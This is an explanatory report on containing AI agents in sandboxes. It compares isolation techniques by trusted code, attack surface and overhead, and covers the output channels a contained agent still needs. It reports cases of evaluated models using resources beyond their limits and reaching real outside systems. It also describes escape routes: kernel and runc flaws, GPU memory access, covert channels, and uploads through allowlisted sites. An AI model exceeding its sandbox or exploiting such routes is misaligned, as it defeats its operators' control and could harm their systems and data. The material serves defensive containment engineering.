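# Sandboxing and Containing Risky AI Systems: Reliability, Cost and Warranted Verification

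## What containing an AI system means

Containing an AI system means keeping all of its effects within limits that its operator has stated. Operators usually combine a sandbox, which restricts what a program running inside it can read, change and contact, with network limits and staff procedures. Sandboxes are much older than today's AI. Browsers use them to run web page code, phones use them to run apps, and analysts open suspected viruses in them to see what the viruses do. AI developers use sandboxes to test models whose behaviour they do not yet know, and also build them into finished products so that a system can work on some of a customer's files without access to the rest of the computer.

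Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use "sandbox" more loosely, for simulators, digital twins (virtual copies of a physical machine) and supervised trials, which support different conclusions. A driving simulator may show how a car's software handles rain without stopping that software from sending data over the network. Only the security meaning, restricting a program that nobody has reason to trust, matters for containment.

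### How a program reaches the outside world

On its own, a running program can do little more than calculate within its own memory. It can reach files, the network card and other programs only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. To open a file, the program makes a system call, which specifies the operation and the file's name in an agreed form and switches the processor to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program may open the file, then either opens it or returns an error. Network traffic also requires system calls, one to open a connection and others to send data through it. The processor prevents programs from bypassing the kernel by reserving certain instructions for it and checking every memory reference an ordinary program makes against the range the kernel has assigned to that program.

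A language model has even less direct access to the outside world, because it only produces text. It can affect that world when someone turns it into an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An ordinary program, the agent runtime, reads the model's text. When the text contains a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or fetch a web page, the runtime carries out the request, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. The tools are also ordinary programs, and they make ordinary system calls.

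Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix a bug in its code. The model outputs a request to run the tests, the runtime starts the test program, the test program makes system calls, and the kernel carries them out. However capable the model is, its effects on the machine pass through a small number of points where an engineer can add a check.

### The parts of a boundary

The isolation boundary is the point at which a mechanism blocks or checks a contained program's requests. For the shop's agent, it could be the kernel's check on system calls, which lets the agent open the source code folder but not the customer records folder. An instruction to stay out of the customer records folder is not a boundary because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, only the model itself enforces it, and text that reaches the model later can override it.

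A single boundary is seldom enough to contain an AI system. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes how the company contains its Claude models. In an account of the sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic explains why the sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. If an outsider took control of an agent with unrestricted network access, the agent could send out secret keys stored on the machine. If that agent had no network access but could change any file, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

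The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. In the shop's case, it includes the processor, the kernel, the program that sets up the sandbox, and the settings in which an engineer listed the permitted folders. The test program is outside it, so its bugs don't weaken the boundary. "Trusted" means only that the operator depends on these parts, whether or not they are reliable.

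The attack surface is the part of the trusted computing base that the contained program can send input to. A modern kernel offers hundreds of system calls, and each one runs kernel code on data that the calling program chose. If the sandbox allows only a few dozen calls, the agent can no longer send input directly to the code behind the others, though that code is still on the machine. Pirch and colleagues list what agents add to the attack surface: tools, third-party code, stored state and the ability to extend a system while it runs. They count over 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, between its release in November 2025 and their writing in 2026.

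Blast radius is the most damage a system could do with the access it has. If the shop's agent has the password for the live customer database instead of one filled with invented test customers, it could destroy every real record, even though the boundary is just as strong. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. Better safeguards and training have made failure less likely while the possible damage has grown, so the overall risk could have risen or fallen.

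Containment also differs from supervision, in which a person approves each action. Supervision depends on that person's attention, while a boundary enforced by the kernel does not. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company also reports that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

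### Isolation, confinement and containment

Writers on the subject often use "isolation", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably, though the words name different aims. Isolation keeps programs apart, as when a hosting company runs two customers' software on one machine and neither can touch the other's memory. Confinement prevents a program from leaking information. Containment prevents all effects that the operator has ruled out, such as deletions, purchases or messages to staff. An agent that leaks nothing can still wipe a disk, so confinement does not guarantee containment. Isolation does not guarantee it either, because an engineer may install a harmful patch written by the agent outside the sandbox.

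*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the settled definitions of the two older terms. Complete isolation separates users or programs into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. Confinement lets a borrowed program read data but stops it from passing the data on. Confinement is harder to achieve because the program needs the data to be useful.

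Lampson (1973) had described the difficulty two years earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer running someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Even if the service can reach only the data that the customer grants it, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson therefore asked for a constraint that would prevent any program from leaking data, and accepted that some programs would stop working under it.

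He then listed ways a service could leak data. It might store the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, send the owner a message, or encode the data in the bill. It might also vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the variation as a signal. This last method is the origin of the term "covert channel", which means a path that nobody intended to carry information.

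Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this, but Lampson called that rule "quite impractical" because it forbids even calls to the supervisor, the forerunner of the kernel. His replacement allows a confined program to call another program if that program is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and a trustworthy supervisor must block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For known channels, he proposed that the customer should determine what goes into them and that the supervisor should enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Even in this first statement of the problem, he noted that enforcement might take a lot of resources, and that a customer willing to tolerate some leakage could use fewer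 by limiting its rate.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. Least privilege, one of the two that underlie almost every sandbox, requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. The shop's agent gets access to only the source folder and the test database, which limits the damage it can do. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is suspected.

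Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are apt to forget it. Reusing the result of an earlier check, a common way to save time, is therefore suspect, because the operator may have withdrawn the permission since. Singh and colleagues apply both principles to AI sandboxes as the rules for deciding which accesses a boundary must control. Existing agents often break them. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the control on file access ran at the same privilege level as the processing of incoming text, so no privilege boundary separated the part most exposed to outsiders from the part that guarded the files.

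The 1975 paper also explains why checking a boundary is hard in principle. Security is a negative requirement, so the designer has to show that no path leads out, which means anticipating every threat. Normal use does not reveal improper paths, because normal users do not try them. Somebody has to inspect the protecting software line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. The paper therefore recommends keeping the design small, a principle it calls economy of mechanism. The effort needed to verify a trusted computing base depends largely on its size.

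### The same problem with an AI inside

Researchers studied how to confine AI well before there were agents to confine. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) lists a 2012 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on the AI "confinement problem". Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy gave the first broad engineering treatment in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with roughly human ability in every area. They define containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and maintaining the integrity of what its developers observe during tests.

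Lampson's customer did not need that last clause. Babcock and colleagues add it because their container is for experiments, and an experiment is worthless if its subject can edit the results. They therefore say a container should block unintended channels, protect logs, support reliable checks that can halt the system, make runs repeatable, allow a reset to a clean state, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. Unplugging the network cable meets only some of these requirements, and in 2016 they knew of no software that met them all.

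They also saw that tests to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Developers test a system to learn its abilities and motives, but a system that knows it is being tested has reason to try to pass, and perhaps to take control of the test. A container therefore has to hold against a system considerably more capable than its developers expect.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites an apparent consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement successfully, and quotes the philosopher David Chalmers to the effect that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. "Pointless" seems more accurate, because an operator who learns nothing from a system has no reason to run it. Lampson had rejected total isolation on similar grounds. The same work reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program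 and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Because they treat that decision as part of containment, they conclude that containment is incomputable. The proof covers only the general case, and leaves open what one can establish about a particular program or boundary. Many boundaries also don't depend on predicting what a program will do. For example, an operator who removes the network card doesn't need to work out what the program would have sent.

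Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how burdensome it is, rather than treating it as all or nothing. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for instance by letting it answer only multiple-choice questions. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but probably would not be enough for systems that had demonstrated self-improvement.

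### Four reasons for risk

An AI system may need containing because it makes mistakes. For example, a shop's agent might misread a folder name and delete the wrong folder without intending any harm.

The agent may also have been hijacked by an instruction in a customer's message, which it follows as if the shop had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, so the model has to tell the two apart.

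A third possibility is that the system pursues a goal its operator does not share, though the line between this and error is not always clear. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports an Anthropic test with routine tasks and deliberately weakened sandboxes, in which models improperly used resources outside their limits in between 0.6% and 25.8% of scenarios, depending on the model. Whether an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned job has made a mistake or has a goal of its own depends partly on how one describes it, but the boundary has to stop it in either case.

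Error, hijacking and divergent goals make a system more likely to try something outside its limits, while skill at attacking software makes the attempt more likely to succeed. An unskilled agent that tries to exceed its limits gets an error message from the kernel, but a skilled one may find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel.

Ordinary sandboxes were built for error and hijacking. The standard example is the browser, where a hostile page may exploit bugs in the code that displays it and take that code over, and the sandbox limits what the attacker gains. Sandboxes for analysing viruses do hold code with a hostile purpose, but the virus's author fixed its behaviour in advance and isn't inside to study the sandbox. Babcock and colleagues considered malware containment the closest well-studied relative of AI containment, but still found its requirements significantly different. Ordinary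 practice also relies on people finding and repairing flaws faster than attackers can use them, which is less safe to assume when the contained program can look for flaws itself. Escape doesn't always require an unknown flaw, either. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* recounts cases in 2026 in which models under evaluation reached real outside systems, some involving flaws in the isolation and others configuration errors.

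No sandbox is therefore guaranteed against all four. An operator can pay for a stronger boundary, give the system less access and accept that it will be less useful, or spend the money on examining the boundary and the system before the run. The operator has to work out how much reliability a given outlay buys and how much checking is still needed.

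## Isolation techniques and what each one trusts

Suppose the shop's agent starts a test program that tries to open checkout.py, which it needs, and customers.csv, which it should never read. Every isolation technique can allow access to the first file and block access to the second. The techniques differ in which software makes that decision and in the size of the trusted computing base that the decision depends on.

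For most techniques, the largest part of that base is the kernel of the host, the real machine. The Linux source runs to tens of millions of lines, much of it drivers for devices that a given machine doesn't have, and nobody can inspect it line by line as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Designers therefore try to reduce its attack surface. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured that surface for five sandbox products on one server, with default settings. They ran a trivial command and a Python script that loads two data-analysis libraries, each a hundred times, and counted how many different system calls reached the host's kernel. They did not measure how much kernel code each call uses, but their counts make it possible to compare techniques that otherwise have little in common.

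### Process restrictions

The techniques with the least overhead run the test program as an ordinary process and have the host's kernel apply stricter rules to it. Linux has two main mechanisms for this, seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp is a filter that the kernel runs at the start of every system call. It can block whole kinds of call, but it can't block them by file name, because the filter receives only the memory address of the name. Landlock can restrict access to particular files. Before the test program starts, the agent runtime gives the kernel a list of folders that the program may read or write, and neither the program nor anything it launches can lift the restriction afterwards.

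When the program tries to open checkout.py, the seccomp filter allows the call, the kernel finds the file, Landlock checks that its folder is on the list, and the kernel opens it. The request for customers.csv goes through the same steps until the Landlock check, which returns an error.

Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives the program a private view of the file system without the customer records folder. On a Mac, the kernel enforces a similar policy through Seatbelt. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) puts all of these in one class because the contained program shares the host's kernel. He finds that these sandboxes and language-level ones dominate the market for coding agents, and he counts those built into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among them.

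*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp into an agent sandbox that needs no administrator rights. Some decisions depend on facts that aren't known in advance, such as the address behind a website's name. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. An old problem with this approach is that a program with several threads could change an argument after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel uses it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the network address, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself from that copy. Landlock handles file permissions, which don't have this problem. Sandlock can also redirect the agent's changes to checkout.py into a separate folder, so the operator can review them before keeping or discarding them.

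Sandlock, including its supervisor, is about 7,000 lines of Rust, which one person could read. The operator also has to trust the agent runtime and the whole host kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks they defend against, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

In return, Sandlock adds little overhead. On a six-core AMD workstation with 8 GB of memory, Wang and Zheng found that it added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command, the median of 20 runs. Docker, a container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 writes per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the noise. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate.

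Those Redis figures come from a test with fixed rules, which the kernel mostly enforces alone. When the supervisor had to handle every network message, a short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker added no measurable delay. The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model, but they might matter for a busy database. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once Wang and Zheng had given them access to their temporary folders. Sandlock does not start on Linux versions older than 6.12, because they lack some of the Landlock rules it relies on.

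### Containers

A container gives a program its own file tree, taken from a prepared image, and limits its memory and processor time. When the test program tries to open checkout.py, the host's kernel looks for it in the container's tree, where an engineer has attached the source folder. The kernel cannot find customers.csv because nobody attached the folder that holds it. The kernel that controls which files the program can reach is still the one that serves every other program on the machine.

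In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test of Daytona, a container-based product, the kernel version visible inside the sandbox matched the host's exactly. The contained program could therefore trigger any flaw in the host's kernel that an ordinary program could. They counted 57 different system calls for the trivial command and 62 for the Python script, the most of the five products. Docker normally adds a seccomp filter that blocks some calls, but they found no filter on any of the 15 threads they examined in Daytona's default installation. Two operators who both say they use containers may therefore have quite different levels of isolation, depending on whether such a filter is active.

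The trusted computing base also includes the software that assembles the container. Many agent sandboxes use a program called runc for this, and a flaw in runc let a crafted container reach the host's files. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed this in the US government's vulnerability database. Developers have since fixed the flaw.

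Containers need little memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle container and about 200 MB at peak, so 512 of them took up 5% of the memory on a 2 TB server. Containers start more slowly than Sandlock, taking roughly a quarter of a second based on Wang and Zheng's ratio. They can't run software made for another operating system or anything that needs its own kernel.

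### A kernel in user space

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary process, written in Go, that reimplements much of Linux. When the test program makes a system call to open a file, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry using seccomp or the processor's virtualisation features. The Sentry interprets the call with its own code and requests the file from a helper process, the Gofer. The Gofer can supply checkout.py because it has access to the source folder, but it has no access to the customer records folder, so the test program gets an error if it tries to open a file there.

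A hostile program would normally have to exploit a fault in the Sentry or the Gofer and then another in the host's kernel to reach the host. The Sentry is large, at some hundreds of thousands of lines, but it is written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C code. Its access to the host is narrow. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that a seccomp filter on all 30 of its threads allowed 84 system calls, and that the Sentry used 33 of them for the trivial command and 41 for the Python script.

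Passing every call through another program takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. The agents waited between 500 and 3,000 ms for each answer from the model, so the connection delay hardly mattered. The slower file reads would matter much more for a job that compiles a large program.

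*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) points out that gVisor also runs fewer programs than Docker because it omits some system calls, including the one that sets up io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing files. Omitting that call improves security, since attackers have found several exploitable faults in Linux's version of the interface.

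### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the test program its own kernel, the guest kernel, running on simulated hardware. The request for checkout.py goes to the guest kernel, which locates the file on its virtual disk and requests those blocks. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that simulates the disk, reads the blocks from an image file and copies them into the guest's memory. The host never receives the file's name. The file customers.csv is safe because nobody put it in the image.

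The hypervisor and the processor keep the guest out of memory that does not belong to it by passing every address the guest uses through a second translation table, which the guest cannot change. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. The operator has to trust KVM, the processor, the monitor and the host code that the monitor calls. The operator does not have to trust the guest kernel, because a program that takes it over still has to get past the hypervisor or the monitor.

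Monitors vary greatly in size. QEMU, which can simulate many kinds of computer, has well over a million lines of code. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for microVMs, has tens of thousands, because it simulates only a few devices. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that cloud providers typically replace QEMU with such minimal monitors. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, Firecracker used 13 different system calls no matter which program ran in the guest, and its filter allowed only 55. Kata Containers puts a small virtual machine around each container, so operators can keep using their container tools.

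An agent also needs a way to receive files and return its work, and each way adds code to the trusted computing base. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) builds the virtual disk from the source folder, leaves out files that usually hold passwords or keys, and takes the agent's changes back as a patch, which a program on the host checks file by file. Its microVM has no network card, only a few channels to a program on the host. This host software is about 25,600 lines of Go, several times the size of Sandlock, and some of it has to parse data that a hostile guest chose.

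SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for coding agents on a Mac, shares a folder instead. When the agent opens checkout.py, the guest kernel sends the file request to the host, which opens the real file. The agent's edits therefore appear at once, but it can also damage anything in the shared folder. Prasakis accepts this risk because developers expect an agent to work on the folder they started it in. The user has to approve the transfer of any file from elsewhere, and does so outside the sandbox. The password for the model's service also stays outside, where a small proxy on the host adds it to the agent's requests. SideKernel's monitor runs on Apple's virtualisation framework, so the user has to trust Apple's code as well as Prasakis's.

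Start-up times for microVMs depend heavily on what the tester counts. The most commonly repeated figures, as in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), are a 125 ms boot time and 3 MB of memory per machine. They come from Amazon's 2020 paper on Firecracker, and the memory figure covers only the monitor, not the guest kernel or its programs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which promotes a competing product, timed the whole process up to a running container and measured a much longer start-up for Firecracker. In that test, Kata and Firecracker both started more slowly than Docker and gVisor.

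Operators can avoid the boot by saving a running machine's memory and restoring it later. *DeltaBox* (2026) timed this on E2B, an agent sandbox built on Firecracker. Saving took 1,072 ms and restoring took 425 ms, of which 61% was spent waiting for the agent's first response after the machine had resumed. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that starting a new microVM always takes more work than copying a process because the host has to create new virtual processors, disks and network interfaces, which machines cannot share.

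In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the remaining delay to the guest's operating system rather than to virtualisation. They replaced that system with a minimal kernel that handles only memory and processes and forwards all requests for files and network access to a second virtual machine, shared by all of a customer's programs. Their small virtual machines start in a few milliseconds. If the result holds up, a strong boundary need not be slow. However, programs in C, C++ and Rust have to be recompiled for Nanvix, and a customer's programs are less well separated from each other than from those of other customers.

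DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, makes heavy use of both containers and microVMs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, report that one server holds up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. This fourfold difference partly reflects different workloads, since the company uses containers for ordinary programming tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones. Tasks that need Android or a graphical desktop run in full virtual machines, which use the most resources.

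It is not settled whether a microVM is a stronger boundary than gVisor, though it is usually ranked as one. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface* rates gVisor below full virtualisation because gVisor relies on the host's operating system, but a virtual machine monitor running on KVM relies on it too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested how many of 14 kernel features, all used in past attacks, a contained program could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in the Firecracker-based E2B, 11 and 12 in two other microVM products, and 11 in Daytona's container. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, so these counts do not rank the products by safety. They do show that an operator can infer little from the technique alone, without an examination of the particular product and its settings.

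### Language-level isolation

The form of a program's code can also confine it. WebAssembly, first designed for web browsers, is a set of simple instructions that includes none for making a system call. A developer compiles the test program to WebAssembly, and a runtime translates it for the processor. The test program can reach anything outside its own memory only through functions that the runtime provides. To open checkout.py, it calls a function that checks that the file is in a folder the operator has granted, then makes the system call. If the program tries to open customers.csv, which is outside those folders, the function returns an error without sending the request to the host's kernel.

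The runtime also has to stop the program from reading or writing outside its own block of memory, either by checking addresses or by arranging memory so that every possible address falls in a safe range. Software fault isolation does the same for ordinary machine code. A tool rewrites the program so that every memory access and jump stays within its region. A small checker can confirm this before the program runs, so the operator no longer has to trust the compiler. Researchers have formally verified at least one such system, as the title of *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) indicates.

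WebAssembly's trusted computing base is the runtime, its compiler and every function the runtime offers to the program. Small runtimes have tens of thousands of lines of code, and fast ones with optimising compilers have many more. The runtime still relies on the host's kernel, but the contained program cannot choose its own system calls. Segarra and colleagues point out that the contained code may share a process with other code, so an error in the runtime can expose that process's memory directly.

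The slowdown depends on how the runtime translates the program. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) ran PolyBench, a set of numerical programs, in a small runtime under Linux and found that the programs ran 23.6% slower than native code. On microcontrollers, the very small processors in appliances, *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) collects published slowdowns from 1.14 to 36 times. Only runtimes that compile the program in advance came near the low end, while those that interpret it step by step usually slowed it more than tenfold.

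For agents, WebAssembly's compatibility is a greater obstacle than its speed. A coding agent constantly installs packages and starts other programs, most of which exist only as ordinary Linux software. WebAssembly suits a single tool that an engineer has prepared in advance, such as a file format converter.

### Hardware-isolated environments

In every technique so far, someone who controls the host's kernel controls the sandbox. Some recent processors can protect a virtual machine from its host by using hardware and firmware to prevent the host's kernel from reading or changing the machine's memory. Cloud companies offer these confidential virtual machines to customers who don't want to trust the provider. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to contain agents.

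Airlock gives each agent two confidential virtual machines. The agent and its tools run in the workload machine. The Airlock machine runs the software that enforces the rules and holds the real passwords and the log. The workload machine has two usable devices, a file system and a socket (a connection for exchanging messages), and the Airlock machine serves both. Even if the agent takes over the workload machine's kernel, it can only send requests through those devices.

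When the test program requests checkout.py, the workload kernel turns the call into a file request and places it in memory that only the two machines share. Firmware then signals the Airlock machine without involving the host. A file server there looks up the path inside the exported folder, rejects any link that leads out of it, and queries a policy engine. The server returns the contents of checkout.py but returns an error for customers.csv.

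The operator has to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel. Airlock therefore shrinks the attack surface much more than the trusted computing base. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole design, including some in parts the operator doesn't have to trust. The host can still stop the agent from running, and a host that colludes with the agent may exchange information with it through timing.

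They found no processor on sale with the Arm features they needed, so they measured speed on a small development board that imitates these features in software. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, and reads from the workload machine's own cache hardly slowed. But writes that a program forces to disk immediately, which are important for databases, took 2.5 times as long. Large transfers over the socket ran at 30 to 49% of normal speed.

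The effect on complete tasks was smaller. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues also examined, attempted 12 tasks six times each with and without Airlock. The average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, an increase of 7%. Time spent on the local machine rose by 33%, but calls to the model took up most of the total. Keeping a record that nobody can alter afterwards added another 4%. The 7% is an estimate from an early prototype. The agent's steps varied between runs, and nobody checked whether its answers were correct.

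### A separate machine with no network

An operator can also run the agent on its own computer, with no connection to any other device. The test program can still read checkout.py through that computer's kernel, but customers.csv is on a different machine, and no sequence of system calls can reach it. Even if the agent takes over the kernel, the disk and the firmware, it cannot reach anything the operator cares about.

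With an air gap, the operator trusts physical facts, such as that nobody has plugged in a cable and that the wireless chips are absent or disabled. The operator also trusts the people who bring in the source folder on one drive and take out the agent's patch on another. The computer that reads the returned drive processes data the agent chose, so its file system driver and whatever program opens the patch are part of the attack surface. That code may be large, but the agent gets only one attempt per delivery and sees no response between deliveries.

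Programs run at the machine's full speed, with no virtualisation to slow them. However, each isolated agent needs a whole computer, and resets are slow because staff have to reinstall a machine whose firmware they no longer trust. A microVM can return to a saved state in half a second. The agent also can't download packages as it works, or use a model that is offered only over the internet. A laboratory testing its own model can copy it onto the machine instead.

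### When the sandbox needs a graphics processor

Most agMost agents' sandboxes don't need a graphics processor (GPU), because only the tools run inside and the model runs elsewhere. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek runs training code on trusted GPU servers, which a single gateway connects to the machines that hold the sandboxes. A sandbox does need a GPU when the task itself uses one, such as training a small model, or when the model has to be inside the sandbox.

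GPUs have their own processors and firmware, and they weaken a virtual machine's boundary by copying data to and from main memory without going through the main processor. The tables that confine the guest's ordinary memory accesses don't apply to those copies. With a simulated disk, the monitor examines each request before it copies any data. If the operator passes a real GPU through to the guest, however, the guest's driver controls the GPU directly and can choose which addresses it uses.

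The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is then the only mechanism separating the GPU from the rest of memory. This hardware translates every address the GPU uses and blocks those outside the guest's share. The operator must trust the IOMMU, the host's settings for it, and the GPU itself, a complex device whose firmware few outsiders can inspect. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the experimenters passed GPUs through to their virtual machines and made sure that no other device shared an IOMMU group with the GPUs. The paper still says this weakens the boundary, and notes that cloud providers avoid direct pass-through for untrusted work.

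*Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024) describes API remoting, in which a library in the guest intercepts each call to the GPU and passes it on for processing. The guest never controls the device, but engineers have to update the library whenever the GPU's software changes. Some GPUs can instead be divided into several virtual devices, one for each guest. The operator then has to trust the GPU's hardware and firmware to keep the guests separate.

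Containers and process restrictions have a different weakness, which is that the contained program sends its requests straight to the GPU driver, part of the host's kernel. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on a laptop whose GPU can't be divided, and accepts that the sandbox would not contain an attack that took over the driver. It also describes gVisor's GPU support as experimental and behind the current drivers. A GPU adds little risk on a separate machine, because all the memory it can reach already belongs to the agent's side.

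### The techniques compared

The overhead measurements below come from different machines and programs, and in several cases from the people who built the system. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running coding agents and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark. The measurements therefore show the rough size of each overhead but are not reliable enough for a precise ranking.

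| Technique | What the operator trusts | Overhead | What it cannot run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The whole host kernel, plus about 7,000 lines for Sandlock | About 5 ms to start and no measurable slowdown of Redis, in Wang and Zheng's test | Software for another operating system; programs that need a forbidden call or folder |
| Containers | The whole host kernel and the container runtime | Roughly a quarter of a second to start; about 50 MB idle | Software that needs its own kernel |
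| Kernel in user space (gVisor) | The Sentry and Gofer, and the host kernel behind 84 permitted calls | 2 to 5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20 to 40% slower | Programs that use missing system calls; many GPU programs |
| MicroVMs (Firecracker, Kata) | Processor, hypervisor, a small monitor and the host code it uses | About 0.4 s to restore a saved machine; a quarter as many per server as containers at DeepSeek | Software for most other operating systems; Firecracker lacks the usual way to share folders |
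| Full virtual machines (QEMU) | As for microVMs, but with a monitor of over a million lines | The highest memory use and slowest start | Little, apart from software that needs hardware nobody has passed through |
| WebAssembly and software fault isolation | The runtime and its compiler or checker, the functions it provides, and the host kernel behind them | 23.6% slower on PolyBench in one small runtime | Programs that nobody has recompiled or rewritten; most command-line tools |
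| Paired confidential virtual machines (Airlock) | Processor, firmware and the whole Airlock machine, but not the host | 7% longer per task on an imitation of the hardware | Anything outside a prototype, until suitable processors are on sale |
| Separate machine with no network | Physical separation, staff, and the computer that reads the results | No slowdown; one computer per isolated agent | Models offered only online; anything that downloads as it works |

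## The channels a contained system still needs

The shop's agent is worth running only if its patch gets out of the sandbox and onto the shop's website. Any isolation technique the operator chooses must leave a way out for the patch, and usually other channels so that the agent can download packages or look things up. This suggests a simple argument that nobody can perfectly contain a useful system, because it must send something out and whatever it sends can carry harm.

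### Testing the premises

The first premise is true almost by definition, since nobody has a reason to run a system that gives them no information, but the output can be very small. A developer who only wants to know whether a model can solve a puzzle needs one bit, for yes or no.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), argues that useful agents need much wider channels. Much of the information they need comes over the internet, where every request for a page also sends data to the page's owner. Tests also work best when the agent can't be sure it is being tested, and a completely sealed environment would make the test obvious. Green quotes an unnamed engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who writes that a model in training may need hundreds of tools. Thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, and each change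 can undermine the assumptions used to secure the boundary. These are the needs of a laboratory that trains general-purpose agents. The shop could manage with narrower channels, since an engineer can load the packages in advance and let out only the patch.

The second premise is ambiguous. If it means that every output can do some harm, it is true even of a single bit, since an agent that wrongly reports a pass on the tests may cause the shop to put a broken checkout page online. But the premise is false if it means that every output can do every kind of harm, because one bit can't hold the customer database.

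Code is an especially risky output because it runs outside the sandbox once somebody installs it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Sandboxing*, describes this limit in Homebrew, a software installer he helps maintain. Homebrew now sandboxes much of the installation process, but the installed applications run with all the user's privileges, and according to its release notes, sandboxing can't make untrusted software safe to run. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explicitly excludes the risks of wrong or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

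The argument therefore rules out a container that no harm can ever leave, but not one that keeps effects within limits the operator has stated, as long as those limits allow for what the outputs could do. The operator still has to work out how much harm could pass through each channel, and this varies enormously.

### Approved destinations

Most operators control an agent's network access with an allowlist, the list of destinations it may contact. When the agent requests a page, a proxy (a program that relays its traffic) checks the destination's name against the list, then forwards or refuses the request. NVIDIA considers control of outgoing traffic mandatory.

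The weakness is that approving one name can allow many functions. Suppose the shop approves a code-hosting site so that its agent can download a library. Anyone with an account can also publish files there. Unless the proxy examines more than the name, the agent can also upload files to the site, perhaps to a stranger's account.

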